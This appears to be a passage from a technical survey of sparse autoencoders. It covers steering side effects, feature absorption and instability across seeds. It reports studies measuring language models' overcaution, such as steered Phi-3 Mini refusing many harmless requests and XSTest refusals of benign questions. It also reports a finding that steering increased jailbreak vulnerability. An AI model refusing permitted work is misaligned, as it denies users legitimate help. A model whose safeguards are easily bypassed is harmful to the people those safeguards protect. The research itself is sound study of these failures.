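In a small trial, Jørgensen and Hansen had Danish undergraduates rate steered texts. The students gave higher ratings than GPT-4o mini on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the model's ratings favoured one method over another. Cai and colleagues' formatting rules provide a stronger check, since a program can verify whether an answer contains a comma. Prompting also did better on that test, so errors by a language-model judge are unlikely to explain all of prompting's lead.

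### Discovering concepts or acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that these poor results come from tasks like detection and steering, where the user names a concept at the start and wants to act on it. They think SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that the user can't name in advance, such as whatever makes some news headlines more popular than others.

They suggest that a detector using SAE features starts at a disadvantage because a reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation. They attribute the steering failure to the fact that instruction-following models already respond well to requests. Neither reason applies to a search for unknown concepts, where the user doesn't yet know what to train a detector on or ask for.

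The first reason is incomplete, because features could still make the information easier to use, especially with little training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification tasks, some with scarce data or wrong labels. Peng and colleagues report that, in these tests, classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat those trained on the original activations in any setting. AxBench found a similar result. Examples of a concept made it possible to find a much better SAE feature, but difference in means detected concepts slightly better with the same examples, so someone who can already supply examples gains little from the dictionary.

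Peng and colleagues describe a use of SAEs for discovery. Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of headlines and selected the features that best predicted engagement. The labels of these features became hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. Features used for discovery don't need to be very reliable, because researchers can test a hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without the SAE, whereas an unreliable feature directly harms the result in detection or steering.

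This check catches false hypotheses but not missing ones. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept that affects engagement, the concept never appears on the list, and the procedure gives no sign that it is missing.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results fit Peng and colleagues' argument better than they might seem to. They steered well after matching features to tags and keeping the best matches, so the dictionary largely determined which concepts they used. Morise's results fit less well, because he chose his seven kinds of question in advance. Peng and colleagues allow for such cases and don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts.

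The two kinds of task also overlap, because researchers sometimes steer to test a discovery. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by changing its activations. Asking the model to write about a rabbit would not have tested the idea. Jørgensen and Hansen see a similar role for steering, which they call "an exercise in *controlled* damage". They consider it less useful in a product than in research, where it can show whether a feature has the effect its label implies.

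## What else changes when one feature is changed?

An edit is specific if it changes the intended property and leaves others as they were. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, scores these two separately, because an edit that does nothing also leaves other properties unchanged. One test copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan. The cause score measures whether it does, and the isolation score measures whether other facts survive, such as that people in Paris speak French. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the editor wanted to keep, since someone might reasonably expect people to speak Japanese if Paris were in Japan.

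### Three sources of unwanted change

Overlapping directions cause interference, as in the earlier example with two features in two dimensions. Interference can help an edit as well as harm it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest steering strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with close neighbours needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was weaker, between −0.16 and −0.27. They suggest that neighbours which also promote refusal strengthen the effect, but they did not measure what else the neighbours changed.

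A feature can also represent more than its label suggests. If a feature labelled "gender" represents social stereotypes in general, raising it will also change how the text treats age, even if the feature's direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's. Correcting for interference would not help, because the feature is too broad.

Later layers can also process an unusual activation badly, because they have learned to handle only the activations that ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a circle to show how easily an edit can leave that range. Suppose ordinary activations have two coordinates and lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance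 of 1.41, although each coordinate is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues also found that even unedited SAE reconstructions in a real language model differed measurably from natural activations.

Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It does harm if it activates part of the network that is inactive on ordinary text. The model may then behave as expected for the wrong reason, or change in a way that appears only on untested inputs. Grant and colleagues demonstrated the harmful cases in artificial examples, so it is unclear how common they are in language models.

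Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the effect on the target from general damage by using pairs of suitable answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The ratio of their probabilities shows which one the model is more likely to write, and their sum shows how likely it is to write a proper review at all. As steering gets stronger, the ratio rises and then levels off, while the sum is highest near zero strength and falls in both directions. They attribute the fall to activations leaving the region that later layers can handle. Their formulas fit the curves well, though that doesn't prove the explanation.

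Comparing edits can help tell the sources of side effects apart. For small edits, interference should grow in proportion to the strength of the edit. If unusual activations cause the damage, moving the activation the same distance along an unrelated feature should often do similar damage.

### Twenty-nine features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. It measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

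In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" while raising the strength of the feature "Gender bias awareness". At strength 0, the model wrote several sentences, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote that "she answered politely" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

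The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. Raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. The feature's name describes the texts that activate it, so raising it doesn't necessarily reduce bias. The same change increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

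Political questions gave a similar result. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

This side effect may come from the model rather than the SAE, because prompting had a similar one. Durmus and colleagues found that the model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% when told that it generally opposed abortion. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in people, so a model that has learned to imitate people may link them however its behaviour is changed. But the model also gave anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time when told to support abortion rights strongly, so a left-right divide doesn't fully explain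 the pattern.

Other methods of reducing bias have side effects too. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods on ten models. One method was a prompt, and none used SAE features. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of 160 attempts. In 31.5% of the checks on other biases, either the bias score or the coherence score got significantly worse.

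A broad effect can also be useful. Two of Anthropic's features, "Neutrality and impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower all nine bias scores. Raising the second from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall score by about 3%. It didn't reduce the model's accuracy on BBQ questions, whereas the neutrality feature reduced it slightly.

These figures are noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question.

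### A refusal feature that lowered test scores

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped these candidates at 12, and feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently.

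They then clamped this feature at 10 and at 12 on larger tests. The refusal rates below come from Wild Guard, a collection that includes requests disguised to mislead the model. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Instruction to consider safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
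| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping at 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, from 52 points to 50, so the feature made the model more inclined to refuse in general rather than better at recognizing harm. At 12, the gap shrank to 28 points. The instruction sometimes caused more refusals of harmless requests than the clamp did. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the model refused 55.2% of them with the instruction and 36.4% with the feature at 10.

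The lower exam scores are harder to explain. The steered model made more mistakes, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other options. At 12, it scored only 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals can't account for the drop, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the model's benchmark answers. Neither can imperfect reconstruction, because they added the reconstruction error back.

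To test whether refusal itself had lowered the scores, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could lower the scores even more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever it represents. This fits the idea that later layers handle unusual activations badly, though it doesn't rule out interference. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B did similar damage, lowering MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1% as refusals of harmful requests on Wild Guard rose from 59.8% to 80.0%.

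Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, got a better result with Gemma 2 2B. They looked for features whose values during the model's answers correlated with success on a task, in this case refusing harmful requests. They took the most strongly correlated feature in each layer and added its direction, multiplied by the feature's average value in successful answers. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.6% to 73.8% on average, and they report that refusals of harmless requests stayed low.

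The strength of the edits may explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues kept one feature at a high fixed value, whereas Cho and colleagues used ordinary values and left every prompt token except the last unchanged. The two studies also used different models and SAEs, so this remains a guess.

Cho and colleagues also propose a side-effect ratio, the share of changed answers that changed for the worse. On MMLU it was 0.21 for their method and 0.41 for fine-tuning, though the two had almost the same accuracy. The ratio is a useful check on accuracy, which can rise slightly even when many answers get worse. But it covers only the questions in that test, so it can't show whether the model's responses to other requests changed.

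### Predicting side effects before an edit

Testing every feature this way would be slow. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether quick measurements could identify the features likely to steer with few side effects. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding the feature's direction with a coefficient of 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

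He measured two properties of each edit. Stability is how consistently the edit changes the scores of possible next tokens. If Δ*ℓ_i* is the list of changes in passage *i*, and the bar marks the average over *n* passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(\Delta \ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta \ell}\big)$$

An edit that always promotes the same words scores close to 1. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer whose values change by more than 0.05. Because stronger edits change more features, Duan also divided this count by the size of the change in token scores.

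For a small edit of strength *α* along *d*, the change in a later feature *j* is roughly

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, (g_j \cdot d)$$

where *g_j* describes how sensitive that feature is to each coordinate of the edited activation. Calculating this for every feature and passage would be expensive, so Duan used simpler clues. They include how crowded the feature's direction is, how often the feature is active, which others are active with it and which output tokens its direction promotes. He fitted a linear formula to some of the features and tested its predictions on the rest.

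The first two columns of figures below are rank correlations between predictions and measurements. Duan then selected groups of 25 to 32 unseen features that he predicted would be clean or messy, and steered them on new passages. The last two columns compare the groups. For this comparison, he ignored the sign of each cosine in the stability score.

| Model | Predicting stability | Predicting collateral count | Stability, clean / messy group | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy group |
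|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions can shorten a list of candidates but can't guarantee a clean edit. In Llama, the clean group had 26% less collateral per unit of effect, while in Gemma the difference was only 4%. Even Llama's clean group had a stability of 0.22, so the same edit pushed the output in quite different directions in different passages.

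The best single predictor also varied between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, while in Llama, at least for collateral, it was how strongly the feature's direction affected the output tokens. Someone with a new model would therefore have to steer a sample of features and fit the formula again. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features needed less strength to steer, and in GPT-2 crowded features had more collateral. This suggests a trade-off, but neither study measured both effects in the same model, so it is unclear whether the features that are easiest to steer also have the most collateral.

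Duan's count of collateral changes includes wanted ones. For example, a nautical feature should activate features for ships and harbours in later layers, and each would count as collateral. His main tests also used a single, modest strength. When he doubled it in GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in collateral shrank.

### Which behaviours should stay the same?

Someone checking an edit can't test everything. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

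- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that behaviours closely related to the target survive.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive when inputs are unusual or deliberately misleading.

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In the reverse of O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to answer these requests while still refusing dangerous ones. They used five kinds of steering vector but no SAE features, because they judged from earlier studies that steering with SAEs works less well.

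Most of the edits looked precise on the usual tests. With a difference-in-means vector, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of such harmless requests, up from 84%. Its share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%, and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not change significantly. But every method made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The researchers had included refusals of harmful requests when building the vectors, but the models still became more vulnerable. They suggest that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to jailbreaks.

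Related behaviours can change a lot even when exam scores do not. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, again without SAE features, and measured the effect on other behaviours. Their entanglement score is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y'_d - y_d\big)^2}$$

where *y_d* and *y′_d* are the model's scores on test *d* before and after steering, and *n* is the number of tests outside the target. Squaring the differences stops gains and losses from cancelling out. Average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 percentage points in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, were among the most affected. Steering against one type of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Applying the vector only to prompts that seemed to need it usually reduced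 the side effects but did not remove them.

A side effect can be nearly as large as the intended effect. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the change along an unintended cultural dimension by the change along the intended one. With simple steering vectors, the overall ratio was 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the model.

### Tests for a precise edit

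An edit should pass six tests before anyone calls it precise. Anthropic's "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature, used to reduce social bias, is one of the more promising candidates, but Anthropic's experiments cover only some of these tests.

1. **The target changes on new inputs.** The feature lowered bias scores in multiple-choice questions. Whether it also does so in essays or advice is unknown.
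2. **An unrelated edit of the same size does not have the same effect.** If any strong push made the model answer more randomly, bias scores could fall for that reason alone. The results count against this, because accuracy on BBQ held up and the gender feature raised bias at the same strengths.
3. **General abilities survive.** They largely did between −5 and 5, as far as MMLU and PubMedQA can show.
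4. **Closely related behaviours survive.** A model that presents several perspectives on everything might give false balance to a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A suitable test would ask such questions and let the model answer at length.
5. **The first four results hold under pressure.** The researcher should repeat the tests in long conversations, in other languages and with users who argue for a prejudiced answer.
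6. **The edit has fewer side effects than a prompt with the same benefit.** Durmus and colleagues compared steering with prompts on abortion and immigration, but not on BBQ. A fair test would ask the model to consider several perspectives, then compare the side effects at a strength where both methods reduce bias equally.

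## Would another dictionary give the same features?

A sentence would have one correct decomposition only if different SAEs agreed on its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for this. The features would have to be unique (no other set does equally well), complete (none is missing) and atomic (none is a combination of simpler ones). Experiments that change the dictionary's size or the random starting point of training cast doubt on whether SAE features meet any of these conditions.

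### Splitting and feature families

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain text. In a larger dictionary, this split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for splitting in embeddings of scientific abstracts. They matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the feature with the most similar direction in a smaller one. Some features recurred almost unchanged. Others covered part of their match's topic, as expected if features split. A few had little in common with any feature in the smaller dictionary, which may have had no features for those topics.

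One dictionary can also contain both a broad feature and narrower ones on the same topic. O'Neill and colleagues call such a group a feature family, with a frequently active parent and rarer children. They find families from the features that are active on the same abstracts:

1. Keep only the features whose labels scored at least 0.8 on two tests.
2. For each pair, count the abstracts that activate both features, *C_ij*, and divide by the number that activate feature *i*. Drop links of 0.1 or less.
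3. Keep the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A feature with no arrow pointing to it is a parent, and the arrows from it lead to its children.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, to find smaller families. Discard near-duplicates.

The division in step 2 matters because broad features are active often. Suppose a feature for galaxies is active on 1,000 abstracts, a feature for spiral galaxies is active on 100, and both are active on 80. The link is 80/100 = 0.8 for spiral galaxies but 80/1,000 = 0.08 for galaxies.

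The median family had five to seven features. As a test, GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's features. The median F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.86, so the features in most families seem to share a topic. Between 23 and 41% of features belonged to a family with a reliable description.

The evidence that the features form a hierarchy is weaker. In the astrophysics dictionaries, children were active with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, compared with only 1.2 to 3.5 times in the computer-science dictionaries. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because the method always picks the more frequent feature as the parent. A parent that is active on ten times as many abstracts as each of its children would be active with each child ten times as often as the children are with one another,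 even if all the features were unrelated.

### Why a general feature can have gaps

Feature splitting does little harm if the general feature stays active alongside the specific ones. But Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a general feature is often inactive on some of the inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature represents the general property there instead. They call this feature absorption.

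Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Let *ℓ* be the model's direction for starting with L, and *n* its direction for everything else about "lion". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation for "lion" is then *x* = *ℓ* + *n*, and the SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

| | Direction of the L feature | Direction of the "lion" feature | Values on "lion" | L1 penalty |
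|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | *ℓ* | *n* | 1 and 1 | 2*λ* |
| Absorption | *ℓ* | (*ℓ* + *n*)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41*λ* |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction for a smaller penalty. A limit on the number of active features also favors absorption, which uses one feature instead of two. The encoder only has to keep the L feature at zero on "lion", which it can do with the pattern *ℓ* − *n*. The reading for "lion" is then 1 − 1 = 0, while the reading for "lamp" is still 1 if the rest of its activation is at right angles to both directions.

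This works because "lion" always starts with L. If *n* sometimes occurred without *ℓ*, the combined direction would add an L that wasn't there. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but produced the absorbed solution when one occurred only together with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in that case.

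They then looked at spelling in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, the feature for words starting with L had split into one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". This is ordinary splitting, and a user who found both features could combine them.

Another SAE had a feature that seemed to represent words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. The "short" feature overlapped with the direction for starting with S about a fifth as much as the S feature did, but its value was about five times the S feature's usual value, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first took the S component out of the feature's direction.

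Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature has most of the effect.

Absorption makes both feature lists and edits less reliable. Setting "starts with S" to zero on "short" would do nothing, because that feature is already zero and the S component belongs to another feature. Similarly, if a dictionary for sentence embeddings had a shipwreck feature, its nautical feature might be inactive on a sentence about a shipwreck. The family method could also miss the relationship between these two features, since it relies on the parent and child being active together.

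### Are the features basic units?

The sparsity penalty can make the features in a larger dictionary more complex, because it favours using fewer features at a time. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active features. A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one.

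To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first, which had 49,152 features for a layer of GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for the Android operating system into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

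The meta-SAE's features were also similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so features in large dictionaries seem to be partly combinations of features in small ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest of the Einstein direction could represent something specific to Einstein. Related concepts may also have overlapping directions in the model itself, in which case a meta-SAE could split a direction that the model uses as a single unit.

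### Different random seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

The features of two SAEs come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them. They used an algorithm that pairs the features one-to-one and maximizes the average cosine similarity between the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder patterns and once on the feature directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

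Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap is still far above chance, since even the closest of 33,000 random directions in a space of this size would usually have a cosine similarity below 0.2 to a given feature. But it is much too low to treat the features from any one run as a complete list.

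The unshared features were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have known that the first feature was possible.

Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the agreement, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. In the paper's 2025 version, Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve). Different starting points can lead to different minima.

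In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a match, defined as a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features were stable, with matches in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, which may be partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only the feature directions.

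Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

But together the unstable features covered much the same part of the space in every run, so they were not just noise. On a map, north and east can describe any position, and so can north-east and south-east. Two SAEs might similarly use different directions to describe the same plane. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial vectors from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a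 real model. Where it is the explanation, two dictionaries could give different features for editing the same content, with neither more correct than the other.

Both studies used activations from inside language models, so the shares could be quite different for sentence embeddings. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, the workshop version of O'Neill and colleagues' work, provides the closest evidence. It reports some universal features that occur across fields, which suggests that some features don't depend on the particular collection of texts, but it doesn't give the share that would reappear with another seed.

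### Features from untrained models

Even a feature that returned in every run could reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

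- all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step

In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, including repeats of the same token.

A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. The control's scores were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was larger for the smallest models.

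A random network can give these results because it keeps much of the structure of its input. If a token's vector is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives another sum with the same feature values:

$$W\sum_i f_i d_i = \sum_i f_i (W d_i)$$

An SAE can therefore find the new directions even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks include steps that aren't matrix multiplications, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments these steps did not destroy the structure and may have strengthened it.

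Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

where *π_v* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token *v*. A feature that is active only on the word "nature" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random models it tended to stay lower. The random models therefore had simpler features that happened to get similar scores.

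Some researchers had already suspected this when the first version of the paper came out. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update...*, an online discussion of whether the result should change people's opinion of SAEs, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that the three random-model features they found in the paper's appendix were all single-token features. Another blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs and expected features from real models to be much better. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had tried a random one-layer model and found many single-token features, but could make little sense of the others.

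The entropy results support these replies. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models, and that their finding concerns the average scores. Comparing features across seeds seems to be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features could still get high label scores.

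*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left the language model unchanged and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training, and in another, the encoder patterns stayed at theirs. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move only while its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

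| SAEs on Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Test that moves Paris to Japan (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | similar or higher |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder patterns | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as full training, but its directions are less random than they sound because the limit leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can move until the cosine between them is 0.6. The versions with completely random parts were clearly worse, though 0.57 is still surprisingly good for editing along random directions. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

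The same study tested SAEs on artificial vectors with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while the other three types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they found were common ones. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance.

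### What the dictionary leaves out

Part of a dictionary's reconstruction error comes from features it lacks. Leask and colleagues showed this by adding features from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding a feature tended to reduce the error if its cosine similarity with every feature in the small dictionary was below 0.7. Adding a feature that was more similar to an existing one tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then counted the same content twice.

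By this measure, 657 of the larger dictionary's features were new. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the small dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this feature was active, the small dictionary's average squared error was 3.29, up from 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the small dictionary's error contained some information about "make sure", though the larger dictionary also reconstructed this text less accurately than the rest.

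A larger dictionary may not remove all of the error. Some comes from shrinkage, which lowers the values of features already in the dictionary. Some may come from concepts that don't lie along a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention days of the week, which a group of GPT-2 features represents as a circle. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and others that not all SAE error can be broken down linearly.

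To find out how much the error matters to the model, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure the loss on the next token. They compare this with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

*R* was 91.5% for the dictionary of 768 features and 94.2% for the one with 1,536. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because they are measured against setting the whole layer to zero, which does enormous damage. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by 10, for example, the 5.8% missing from the larger dictionary's score would raise it by 0.58, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 44%. When Leask and colleagues compared against the average activation instead of zeros, the scores fell to 87.6% and 91.5%.

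This is a good reason to add the reconstruction error back after an edit, as Lee did. However, the error may contain part of the concept that a user wants to remove, and setting the concept's feature to zero would leave that part in the text's vector.

### Nested and pooled dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that the field should prioritize features that agree across runs. Several methods aim to improve this agreement or to reduce absorption, a related problem.

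Matryoshka SAEs train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The smallest has to rebuild the vector on its own, which should discourage absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the feature for words that start with L but not the one for "lion". On "lion", its squared error is 1 if the L feature is active and 2 if it is inactive, so training this dictionary favors keeping the feature active. The larger dictionaries still benefit from absorption, so the result depends on the balance between the smallest dictionary and the larger ones.

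Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that did badly in the test with 3,200 artificial features. They found slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones. However, the artificial features all occurred independently, so the test had no hierarchy in which nesting could help.

HierarchicalTopK applies a similar idea to the number of active features. It trains one dictionary to give good reconstructions with only the few strongest features and also with more of them. Gerasimov and colleagues compared it with other types on GPT-2:

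| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

With 64 active features, HierarchicalTopK had less than a third as many unstable features as TopK, but explained 1.6 percentage points less of the variance. Using fewer active features in an ordinary TopK SAE also improves stability, but by much less for the same loss of accuracy. The old L1 penalty gave the most stable features and the worst reconstruction.

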